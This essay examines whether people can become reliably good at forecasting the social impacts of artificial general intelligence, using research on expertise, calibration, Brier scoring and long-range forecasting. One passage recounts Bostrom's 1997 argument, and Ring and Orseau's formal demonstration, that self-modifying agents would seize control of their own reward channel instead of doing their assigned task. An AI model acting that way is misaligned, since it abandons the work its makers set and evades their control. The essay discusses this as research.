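# Can expertise in the impacts of artificial general intelligence be developed, and what training would it need?

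## What an expert on AGI's impacts would have to do well

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Governments, foundations and AI companies want to know how such a system would affect jobs, wars, science and the distribution of power, and some people work on answering this. It is unclear what their expertise is. Nobody has watched a society absorb AGI, and most of their answers will go unchecked for years. Can anyone become reliably better than others at predicting these effects, and what training would that take?

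Before forecasting anything about AGI, an expert has to deal with disagreement over what the term means. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measure it with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines it as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions, arguing in part that human thinking is not very general. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition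 or a test. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and concluded that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" there. So a forecast of AGI for 2026 is right, wrong or nearly right, depending on whose definition we use.

Luke Muehlhauser tried to define this expertise in *AGI Impact Experts and Friendly AI Experts* (2013), a blog post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works to make smarter-than-human AI turn out well. He wanted to find and train two kinds of experts. "Friendly AI experts" would do the mathematics of trustworthy AI designs. "AGI impact experts" would predict how AI will develop and how AGI will affect society, and work out which interventions improve humanity's chances.

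The post describes a job more than a curriculum, and MIRI was already moving away from that job when the post appeared. In its strategy for the year, published less than three weeks earlier, MIRI (2013) had shifted its research towards mathematics. It explained that good strategic research was hard to buy because very few people had the knowledge and analytic ability to do it. Newcomers also struggled to catch up, it said, because most of the existing analysis had never been written up clearly. A year later, according to *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (MIRI, 2014), the institute was leaving most strategic research to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and others.

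### Reputation and performance

Muehlhauser begins with a reason to distrust experts' judgments of who else is an expert. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson, who studied how people become experts, observed that people recognised as experts by their peers are sometimes no better than novices at tasks central to their field, such as picking stocks, treating psychotherapy patients and making forecasts. Ericsson's *An Introduction to the Second Edition of The Cambridge Handbook of Expertise* also describes a study in which expert auditors disagreed with each other more than less experienced people did. His *Deliberate practice and acquisition of expert performance* describes early studies that did not find that general physicians nominated by colleagues as the best were more accurate than an undistinguished group.

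Ericsson instead defines expertise as reliably superior performance on representative tasks. A representative task captures what the expertise is for, and an examiner can set it to anybody under the same conditions. In chess, the model case, players' success at finding the best move in a given position closely tracks their tournament ratings. Adriaan de Groot established this with masters and club players, and later researchers replicated it. Once a field has such a task, a trainer can test beginners on it, then test them again a year later to see whether the training had any effect. "Reliably" excludes a single lucky success, and "superior" requires a comparison group. Muehlhauser compares experts with laypeople, since he saw little use in a group of credentialed AGI impact experts who predict AGI outcomes no better than the public does.

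Ericsson also notes that the method is limited when a person's eminence rests on a few unique products, such as books, because researchers can rarely isolate what made them possible. A reputation for understanding AGI's impacts often rests on a book or a few essays, so the field does not naturally produce the kind of evidence the definition requires.

### Knowing the arguments, and weighing weak evidence

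At minimum, Muehlhauser asks a candidate expert to have what he calls scholastic expertise, which means knowing the basic debates, the arguments and counterarguments, and who makes them. He says specialists in Zoroastrian theology have this kind of expertise, and so does the philosopher Nick Bostrom on AGI. Most AI researchers don't, because following the debates about AGI isn't their job.

Muehlhauser applies this argument to the panel on long-term AI futures that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened in 2008. He found it hard to see much value in its projections, because none of the participants had known scholastic expertise in the subject and only one, Alan Mackworth, had even a slight involvement in machine ethics. AAAI's published membership list has 25 names, nearly all AI researchers. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the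 panel's chairs, Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about large-scale loss of control. The subgroup that studied these outcomes suggested telling the public how unlikely they were.

The complaint is fair about the panel's membership but somewhat unfair about its work. The panelists reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and some of them wanted research to define it better. They also discussed malware that learns about its victims, although the chairs knew of no such attack at the time. The more serious fault, which further reading would not have fixed, is that Horvitz and Selman's interim report attaches no probability or date to "low likelihood", so nobody can ever say how good a judgement it was.

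A later AAAI panel illustrates the same point. It had 24 members and covered 17 topics, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The list in AAAI (2025) includes Stuart Russell, one of the people to whom MIRI had been content to leave its public outreach in 2014. His inclusion answers the objection about reading, but it isn't evidence that the panel forecasts better. Muehlhauser concedes that, in general, people with scholastic expertise may have no practical advantage beyond knowing which arguments are in play. The psychologist Philip Tetlock had already tested political pundits, who presumably knew their own debates well. In Edge's *How to Win at Forecasting*, he says that many of them struggled to beat chance, and that they were overconfident and slow to change their minds.

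Muehlhauser argues that, beyond the reading, a candidate needs sensitivity to evidence. Scientists can usually wait until the evidence is overwhelming, but a person judging a future technology has to work with what little there is. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio (how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false). Suppose one analyst gives a hypothesis a 20% probability and another gives it 5%. Evidence with a ratio of 1,000 takes them to 99.6% and 98.1%, so they nearly agree. Evidence with a ratio of 2 takes them to 33% and just under 10%. When evidence is weak, the starting point still decides most of the answer, and an analyst who misreads a ratio of 2 as a ratio of 6 doesn't have enough other data to correct the mistake.

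Muehlhauser guessed that people can train their ability to judge probabilities but have hardly tried. He knew of nobody who practised it for hours a day, as serious musicians practise their instruments. Some research on reducing bias supports his guess.

### How to score a forecast

Chess players have ratings that measure their skill. The closest equivalent for forecasters starts with resolved questions, meaning questions whose outcomes are known. Tetlock's tournament for the American intelligence agencies used questions designed to resolve. *Building a better forecast* quotes one about whether a foreign or multinational force would fire on, invade or enter Iran before 1 September 2012. By contrast, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. No judge could settle that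 forecast, because it doesn't specify whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count.

Forecasters attach a probability to each question, and the Brier score measures how far off they were. It is the mean squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

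A lower Brier score is better. Someone who gave a probability of 0.8 to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. Someone who gave it 0.3 scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always answering 0.5. Forecasters also get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% expects to score 0.21, while one who believes 70% but reports certainty to sound impressive expects 0.30.

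A forecaster is well calibrated if about 70% of the things they give a 70% probability happen, and likewise for other probabilities. An expert needs to be well calibrated, but this takes little skill if the questions are easy. As Muehlhauser remarks, anyone can look perfectly calibrated by giving 50% to heads on a fair coin. Brier scores have a similar weakness, since a sports forecaster may well outscore a forecaster of rare disasters just because the sports questions are easier. Comparing two people's scores therefore means little unless they answered the same questions. It also helps to compare them with a simple baseline, such as a straight-line extrapolation of the trend.

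A simple way to start a forecast is with a base rate, which is how often an event of this kind has happened in comparable past cases. If 3 of the last 20 comparable bills became law, a forecaster would give the next one a 15% chance before considering what it says. AGI has no past cases, so the forecaster must choose what to compare it with, and two careful people can choose differently.

Tetlock's own entry in that tournament, the Good Judgment Project, drew thousands of volunteers over four years. It popularized the idea of the superforecaster, a person selected for top accuracy in large forecasting tournaments, usually without special knowledge of the subject. Domain experts, by contrast, are chosen for their knowledge of a field such as AI or economics rather than their forecasting record. Muehlhauser notes that most of the project's questions concerned events only one to six months ahead,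 so it is uncertain whether superforecasters' skill extends to AGI.

### Four tasks

Muehlhauser's description of the job contains three tasks: forecasting AI progress, forecasting social effects, and judging interventions. The long quotation that closes the post, from Bostrom's (1997) *Predictions from Philosophy?*, adds a fourth, which is finding questions that nobody has asked. Bostrom wrote of a starring role "for which the actor is still wanting", that of a polymath who knows enough of many sciences to work on problems that specialists leave to politicians and the popular press. He granted that nobody can be expert in everything and that specialists would go on doing the specialised work, but he thought somebody had to grasp the basic principles of all the relevant fields in order to see which findings mattered. He considered the study of superintelligence, meaning minds that far outperform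 the best humans in every way, a discipline still to be founded. He listed many questions for it, then tried to answer one of them, what would motivate such a mind.

The four tasks are worth treating separately because skill transfers poorly from one task to another. Grandmasters who see a chess position briefly can reconstruct nearly all of its 24 to 26 pieces, while novices can place about four. When the pieces are arranged at random, the grandmasters recall only five to seven. Ericsson reports that skill is similarly narrow in many fields, so a good record on one of the four tasks is weak evidence of skill at the others.

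Forecasting AI progress is the task most like chess. Forecasters predict what AI systems will be able to do and by when, and superior performance means getting a lower Brier score than both other people and a trend line on the same resolved questions. Some questions are easier to answer than others. In a 2016 study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser argued that it is probably easier to foresee what machines will do than how they will do it. He had earlier borrowed Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's distinction between "grind", which is progress that comes from money and hard work, and "insight", which requires a new idea and is much harder to foresee.

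Public statements are a poor basis for judging a forecaster. Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026, and has since said 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Good forecasters do revise their estimates as evidence changes, but he gave no probabilities. He has also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public, which is a different aim from accuracy.

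Forecasting social effects is harder, even for someone who knows exactly what the machines will do, because the effects also depend on how fast firms adopt them, what legislatures forbid and whom voters blame. Many of the useful questions are conditional, such as whether fewer people will work as accountants in 2033 if AI systems can do most of an accountant's work by 2030. Superior performance again means scoring lower than others on the same questions, but a conditional question can be scored only if its condition comes true, so a track record builds slowly. Forecasters can check their progress sooner if they split a large question into parts or name signposts in advance, which are events that would show which future is on its way.

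A Brier score can't measure skill at finding unasked questions, since there is nothing to forecast until somebody has thought of the question. Superior performance would mean raising important questions before others do, as judged by people who later work on them. For example, Bostrom argued in 1997 that a machine motivated by pleasure and able to rewire itself would switch the pleasure on and ignore the physics problem its makers had set it. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau demonstrated the same failure formally, for mathematically defined agents that seize control of their own reward channel. Bostrom seems to have succeeded here, but to judge whether he was reliably good at this, an assessor would need to know about his failures too, and nobody keeps a list of questions that led to nothing. It is also unclear where such questions come from. A speaker in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation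 about MIRI strategy* (2013) expected certain strategic insights to come only from doing the technical research, in which case the polymath's overview would not be enough.

Judging interventions means saying which actions available now would make the outcome better. Superior performance is choosing actions that do more good than the ones other people would have chosen, which is hard to assess because we can't observe the alternatives. For example, MIRI chose mathematics over strategy in 2013, and we can't see what would have happened if it had chosen strategy. Some parts of the task can be checked against results. Muehlhauser, who had moved to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy by 2019, described its practice of making numerical long-range forecasts about its own work, which it can score when they fall due. The scores will show whether its staff can predict what a grant will produce, but the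 same staff could still be badly wrong about whether what it produces makes AGI go any better.

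## Checking whether the subject can be learned

Practice improves performance much more in some kinds of work than in others. Chess players improve over years of serious play, but stockbrokers with long careers still tend to do poorly. Before designing a course for experts on AGI's impacts, a trainer should find out whether their task is more like chess or picking stocks.

### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

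The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein spent several years working out when to trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had built his career on experiments showing errors in intuitive judgment, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose intuitions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they report that they had expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

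They treat intuition as recognition. A cue in the situation brings back a memory, which supplies the answer. For example, experienced nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew, but researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature.

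Recognition works only under two conditions. First, the environment must be regular, meaning that stable relationships connect the cues to later events. Sick infants show early signs, but a trader can predict very little about a stock from public information about the company, because the price already reflects it. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker is regular because a good player's bets make money over many hands, even though many of them lose. Second, people need an adequate opportunity to learn the cues, which takes long practice with quick, clear feedback.

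People can learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands in between, so he infected the patients he had picked and made his own predictions come true. People who warn about AI may face the opposite problem. If a government acts on a correct warning and prevents the harm, the warning looks like a false alarm.

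Confidence is not evidence that the conditions hold, either. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, yet he remained just as sure about each new candidate.

James Shanteau approached the same problem by comparing professions. In his review, he found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters and accountants, and poor performance among stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and not at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Of these professions, intelligence analysis is the closest to predicting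 AGI's effects, so the analysts' poor performance is discouraging.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task itself. Those with a low opinion of experts had mostly studied people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while those with a high opinion had mostly studied static fields such as physics. He associates good performance with tasks in which experts judge unchanging things rather than people's behaviour, and agree about what they are looking at. The problems in these tasks are fairly predictable and recurring, can be split into parts, and are ones where everyone expects some errors. Feedback and objective analysis are available, and decision aids are common. He associates the opposite features with poor performance. He does not weight the features, and several tend to occur together, so the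 list is only a rough guide.

### The argument from missing feedback

Kahneman and Klein don't discuss AGI, but a sceptic can turn their conditions into an argument against training anyone to predict its effects:

1. People become skilled at a task only if its environment is regular and they get feedback from which to learn the regularities.
2. AGI's effects on society follow no regularities that anyone could learn in advance.
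3. Nobody gets feedback on predictions of those effects until it is too late to learn from it.
4. So nobody can become skilled at predicting them.

Because both conditions are necessary under premise 1, the sceptic needs only one of premises 2 and 3 to be true. Anyone defending the training has to refute both, or show that premise 1 is false.

Premise 1 goes further than the evidence for it. Kahneman and Klein's conditions apply to intuition, which is fast and automatic, but a forecaster can also work slowly with base rates and a calculator. Explicit methods have a clear advantage over human judgment where the regularities are weak. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgments with mechanical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and about equally well in 65, and the professionals did better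 in 8. The formulas were often wrong too, but they used weak cues the same way every time, which people find hard to do.

This may not help much with AGI. Building such a formula requires a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, and some reason to think that changing conditions won't soon make the formula obsolete. There is no body of similar cases for AGI, and people generally expect AGI to change conditions.

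Forecasters can still learn to avoid contradicting themselves, which requires no feedback from the future. Suppose someone thinks that a certain catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one in a century is then

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100} \approx 63.4\%$$

People get 100% if they add up the yearly risks and 1% if they average them. A trainer can mark this exercise today. But consistent forecasts may still be wrong. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) gives the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently, perhaps eloquently, about the stars and human behaviour, but whose predictions are unrelated to what happens.

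Premise 3 is plausible for AGI's largest effects, but many smaller questions resolve within months. Forecasters soon find out whether a new model passed a given test, how many chips a company bought or how many firms adopted a product. Kahneman and Klein saw that professionals in finance and intelligence work get ample feedback on short-term tasks, which makes them confident, while the feedback on their long-term judgments is late, sparse and ambiguous. Similarly, a forecaster with a good record of predicting benchmark results a year ahead could easily become overconfident about the 2040s.

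A lot depends on whether skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. The grandmasters' poor recall of random positions suggests it may not, and Larrick and Feiler add that skill at escaping checkmate is unrelated to skill at detecting fraud. That comparison may be too harsh, because chess and fraud have almost nothing in common, whereas forecasting AI adoption over one year and over ten years requires much the same knowledge. People who have made both short-range and long-range forecasts about the same subject would provide better evidence.

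### Forecasts over years and decades

The usual evidence for premise 2 is Tetlock's study of political pundits, published as a book in 2005. Collins's *Expert Political judgment* explains that Tetlock asked experts to rate three possible outcomes of a political or economic event, such as GDP growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The project ran for almost 20 years so that he could see what happened. A second piece by Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years in their field, barely beat a strategy of giving each outcome a one-third chance. It adds that the experts did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, a result commentators rarely mention. Tetlock also divided the experts into "foxes", who know many things, and "hedgehogs", who know one big thing. According to Cato Unbound, an online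 magazine, the foxes had modest but real insight into the future, while the hedgehogs overrated their abilities.

Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's results that long-term political forecasting is "simply impossible". They argue that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody can say how. That is a good reason to doubt detailed forecasts of a century, but Tetlock's 2005 study is poor evidence about the long term, because its main questions resolved within one, three or five years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts did, and say that the study had no data on whether forecasting beyond five years is futile.

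Older forecasts could fill this gap if anyone could score them. In his 2019 review, Muehlhauser asked how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be. Many were too vague to judge, and he notes that even precise ones can be impossible to check in practice, because the information may be secret or hard to find, or a government agency may have stopped measuring the variable reliably. Others are easy to check. A 1980 forecast said the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion. That is fairly close, but the forecast as quoted has no probability attached, so nobody can give it a Brier score. Extending the existing trend might also have done as well.

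Past predictions of AI are even less encouraging. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. They also reported that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, but Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts later traced this to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The people making these predictions mostly had no training in forecasting and never had their predictions scored, so their record is weak evidence about what trained forecasters could do.

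The best evidence on long-range forecasting comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected on the side. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely it was that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power, backed by at least one test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people much the same thing, and added 40 questions about whether countries would lose territory to secession or see their borders change. The last of these forecasts came due in 2022. Some of the people he asked were experts, who had worked or written on the subject, and the others were highly educated generalists.

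Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-moving variables, which change rarely but not so rarely that anyone could safely predict no change. Only 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions had seen a change after 25 years. The average Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Generalists | Always giving the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
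| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The last column is a harder benchmark than it looks, because it uses the base rates that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in 1988 or 1997. On nuclear weapons, the experts still beat it easily at 10 and 25 years, and they beat the generalists too. At 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, while the generalists had given 52% and 13%. The experts were also less prone to false alarms. When they gave a country more than 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. On borders, the experts had no advantage, and errors grew about two and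 a half times as fast as the horizon lengthened.

Tetlock and colleagues find it plausible that expertise helped in forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not border changes, because the science is better. Building a bomb depends on engineering that specialists understand well, and there are no comparable principles for why borders move. The researchers also suspect that a few simple questions would reproduce most of the experts' nuclear forecasts: whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether its leaders think its existence is under threat, and whether alliances could reassure them or sanctions and aid dissuade them.

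These results count against the claim that long-range political forecasting is always impossible, but they are fragile. All the nuclear changes came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The comparison of experts with generalists overstates the statistical significance because it treats each country at each horizon as a separate observation, even though a single test explosion can settle both the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. The authors say they posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". They also calculated how the war forecasts they collected in 1997 would have scored if a nuclear war had occurred between 1997 and 2007. The proliferation experts had thought war less likely than the generalists did, so they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the generalists' 0.73.

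The study gives slight reason to hope that short-range skill carries over to the long range. Accuracy fell more slowly in the subject where experts were already ahead at short range, as we would expect if skill did carry over. But this comparison covers two subjects, and the experts' lead at five years was only 0.01.

The study helps less with premise 2 as applied to AGI. By 1988, specialists had spent over four decades watching countries seek nuclear weapons or decide against them. There is no such record for AGI, and no reason to expect its effects to develop slowly. The AGI questions most like those about nuclear proliferation are probably about chips, electricity and data centres, where engineering limits what can happen.

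### Probabilities of human extinction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply the sceptical case to the question of whether AI will wipe out humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a doubter only with past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement backed by a track record.

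Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as comparable past cases for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory helps estimate the risk from asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and physicists can estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. We have no comparable model of technological progress and government.

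That leaves judgement, which varies widely between people. In a 2022 tournament, high estimates of extinction risk from AI experts were at least 100 times the low ones from superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide whom to believe, partly because extinction is so unlike anything these people have forecast before, and partly because scoring rules barely penalize overestimating rare risks.

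They support the point about rare risks with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability of an event. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is better, but their forecasts differ on only 1% of events, and only slightly. They calculate that F would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the Brier score, and a hundred million under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. They conclude that this kind of error is "simply empirically undetectable".

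That conclusion depends on F and G forecasting different sets of events, which is an odd way to compare two people. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck affects both scores equally and cancels out. Write ε for G's minimum of 0.01. Under the Brier score, G's average disadvantage per question is ε³/3, and the difference between their scores on a question has a standard deviation of about ε²/√3. A 95% chance of F coming out ahead requires an average lead of 1.645 standard errors, so the number of questions is

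$$N \approx \left(1.645\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^2/\sqrt{3}}{\varepsilon^3/3}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{3}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 \approx 81{,}000$$

The logarithmic score gives a similar number. Only one question in a hundred separates F from G, so about 1,000 questions are enough if a tester sets only questions with true probabilities below 1%. A tester needs fewer questions to detect large overestimates. Someone who gives 1% to each of 500 unrelated disasters expects about five of them to happen, and if those forecasts are right, the chance that none happen is below 1%. So a trainer can find out whether a person exaggerates rare risks in general. But I think Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't assume a person who judges floods and coups well also judges extinction from AI well.

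Narayanan and Kapoor's critics have made several replies. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that people can have even about an event that has never happened. But Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that unique events can have probabilities. They object to governments restricting people's freedom based on numbers that nobody can justify to those people.

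Aryeh Englander makes a better objection in a comment on the essay at AI Snake Oil. If nobody can estimate the risk, then Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase that risk. Their essay puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. That may be right as a principle of government, but it doesn't make their own prediction more reliable.

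Other defenders of these forecasts say that rough numbers are useful even when nobody can check the final answer. Suppose one person puts the risk of extinction at 10% and another at one in a million. Both can estimate the chance that an AI-enabled cyberattack will shut down a power grid, and say how much such an attack would change their estimates of extinction risk. If the attack happens, we learn which of them was more surprised. This is a reason to ask experts for numbers, but it doesn't support the 10% estimate itself.

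Despite their scepticism about other AI forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a person who has predicted AI milestones well is likely to go on doing so, which contradicts premise 3 for predicting milestones. But they warn that questions with checkable answers may not be very meaningful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters together gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast because the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, exam results don't even show whether AI will replace workers.

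### Rating three questions

Suppose a trainer is considering three questions for a course. How much computing power will the world's AI chips provide at the end of next year? In a national survey two years from now, what share of firms will say they use AI? Will people keep control of AI systems for the first ten years after AGI arrives? The table shows how each question rates on Shanteau's features.

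| Feature that goes with good performance | AI computing power next year | Firms' AI use in two years | Human control after AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The things judged hold still | Mixed: data centres take years to build, but plans change | Poor: products and prices keep changing | Poor |
| Things rather than behaviour | Good: mostly chips and buildings | Poor: managers decide | Poor: people and AI systems both act |
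| Experts agree what they are looking at | Good | Mixed: "using AI" has several meanings | Poor: they dispute what control means |
| Predictable | Good: many orders are already placed | Mixed: earlier surveys show a trend | Unknown |
| Some errors expected | Good | Good | Poor: one failure could be final |
| Repeated | Good: every year | Good: every survey | Poor: it may happen once |
| Feedback available | Good: about a year | Good: two years, with surveys in between | Poor: late or never |
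| Objective analysis available | Good: count chips and multiply by speed | Good: survey data | Poor |
| Splits into parts | Good: by company and type of chip | Good: by industry and size of firm | Mixed: people split it differently |
| Decision aids common | Good: trend models | Mixed | Poor |

The question about computing power looks like the tasks on which Shanteau found real experts. A trainer can ask it every year and expect trainees to improve, but a trend line will also do well, and the trainees have to beat it.

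Firms' use of AI is harder to predict, mainly because it depends on what managers decide. Surveys still give a clear answer regularly, so both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions hold to some degree. With one survey every few months, a trainee would need years to build intuition from this question alone. Until then, it makes sense to use explicit methods, such as starting from the last survey's figure and adjusting it by industry.

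The question about control has no good ratings. The sceptic would rate its predictability "poor" rather than "unknown", but we don't have the cases that would show whether this is right. The trainer can teach the arguments about control and mark trainees' probabilities for consistency, but can't certify that anyone is good at answering the question.

The ratings also depend on the exact wording of each question. If the second question asked whether AI had made firms more productive, experts would disagree about how to measure the effect, and the feedback would arrive later and be less conclusive.

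## Choosing what to know

Once a trainer has found questions on which people can improve, someone has to decide what the candidates should study. Knowing some machine learning, economics, law and politics would help them predict how firms will use AI, but no course has time for all of it.

### Why a research record is weak evidence

Neel Nanda works at Google DeepMind on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. After his talks, people often ask him whether this work will make AGI safer, or whether it matters if some companies ignore safety. He thinks they take his answers far too seriously. In *Good Research Takes are Not Sufficient for Good Strategic Takes* (2025), he argues that a good research record is only weak evidence of good judgement about such strategic questions, though later in the piece he calls it moderate evidence, but far from sufficient.

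His main reason is that strategic questions give little feedback, and Kahneman and Klein considered feedback necessary for skilled intuition. Nanda suspects that some researchers do well only where feedback is plentiful, as in experiments on neural networks, and hold bad strategic opinions that nothing forces them to correct.

The two kinds of work also need different skills. Writing efficient code matters a lot in research but hardly at all in strategy, which requires clear thinking about confusing concepts. Many research projects barely need that skill. Nanda considers groundbreaking work better evidence, especially if someone has done it more than once, and gives Chris Olah's early interpretability research as an example. But someone could achieve an ambitious research goal without having chosen one that will matter when AGI arrives.

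Nanda still wants candidates to have enough technical competence to notice when they are saying something deeply confused, or else easy access to experts who will tell them. They also need a sense of what a technique will eventually be able to do, but they don't need to have read all the recent papers. A trainer could test their technical competence by giving them a short forecast that contains a blunder and seeing who objects. The blunder could be treating a model's explanation of its answer as a record of how it computed the answer.

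Beyond the technical field, Nanda lists knowledge that nobody selected researchers for, himself included:

- what future AI systems will be able to do, and what their psychology will be like
- the economic and political conditions around AI development, such as whether there will be a Manhattan Project for AGI
- which safety measures companies and governments would actually adopt, and how much they would pay for them
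- which companies are likely to reach AGI first, and whether being first will mean much if several get there gradually
- how likely a catastrophe is to come from loss of control, misuse, accidents or wider social causes

Most of these are forecasting questions themselves, so a course can only teach what people would use to answer them. For the Manhattan Project question, that might be the history of wartime research programmes and a government's legal powers over private companies.

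Nanda thinks forming one's own views is useful but somewhat overrated. He advises learning many people's views well enough to argue for them, and then forming an overall picture. The resulting knowledge is close to Muehlhauser's scholastic expertise, and its connection to accuracy is just as uncertain. Nanda also warns that people's opinions often reflect whom they talk to, so a candidate who collects ten opinions from one circle of friends may have learned only one or two distinct views.

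One reader of the post, who works on AI policy, objected that how well research trains strategic skill depends on the field. The reader thought that many social sciences train it well, but that interpretability may be unusually bad preparation because its feedback is so quick. The reader named Francis Fukuyama, James C. Scott and Dominic Cummings as good strategic thinkers. Nanda asked how anyone could tell who is good at this without feedback. The reader mostly looked for political influence, or for people who had spotted a major idea years before it mattered. Nanda replied that very influential politicians have often been incompetent in other ways, and that spotting an idea early is a special case of good forecasting.

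Nanda makes the stronger argument here. The reader went on to cite Fukuyama's "infamous" prediction of the end of history as a claim we can judge only in hindsight, which makes Fukuyama an odd model for trainees. But it is still worth having some social scientists, because they know more than interpretability researchers about several items on Nanda's list.

Another reader described two advantages of being a prominent researcher. People who know a field can tell who else knows it, which helps them decide whom to trust. Prominent researchers also hear confidential information and get time with important people, although more people try to persuade them of things. A course can give an outsider some of the first advantage but very little of the second.

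A third reader said that laypeople have nobody better to listen to than researchers. Nanda partly agreed. If every expert deserves less trust than we thought, we may still listen to the same ones, but we should be much less certain of what we believe.

### The theory of AI or the history of technology

Nanda's list doesn't cover what to learn first. Some writers would start with theoretical questions about AI itself, such as whether it could cause an intelligence explosion and whether people could make it pursue the goals they intend (alignment). Others would start with the history and economics of how technologies spread.

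Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the case for studying history. It separates invention (new methods, such as large language models), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). These proceed at different speeds, so rapid invention doesn't imply rapid effects on society.

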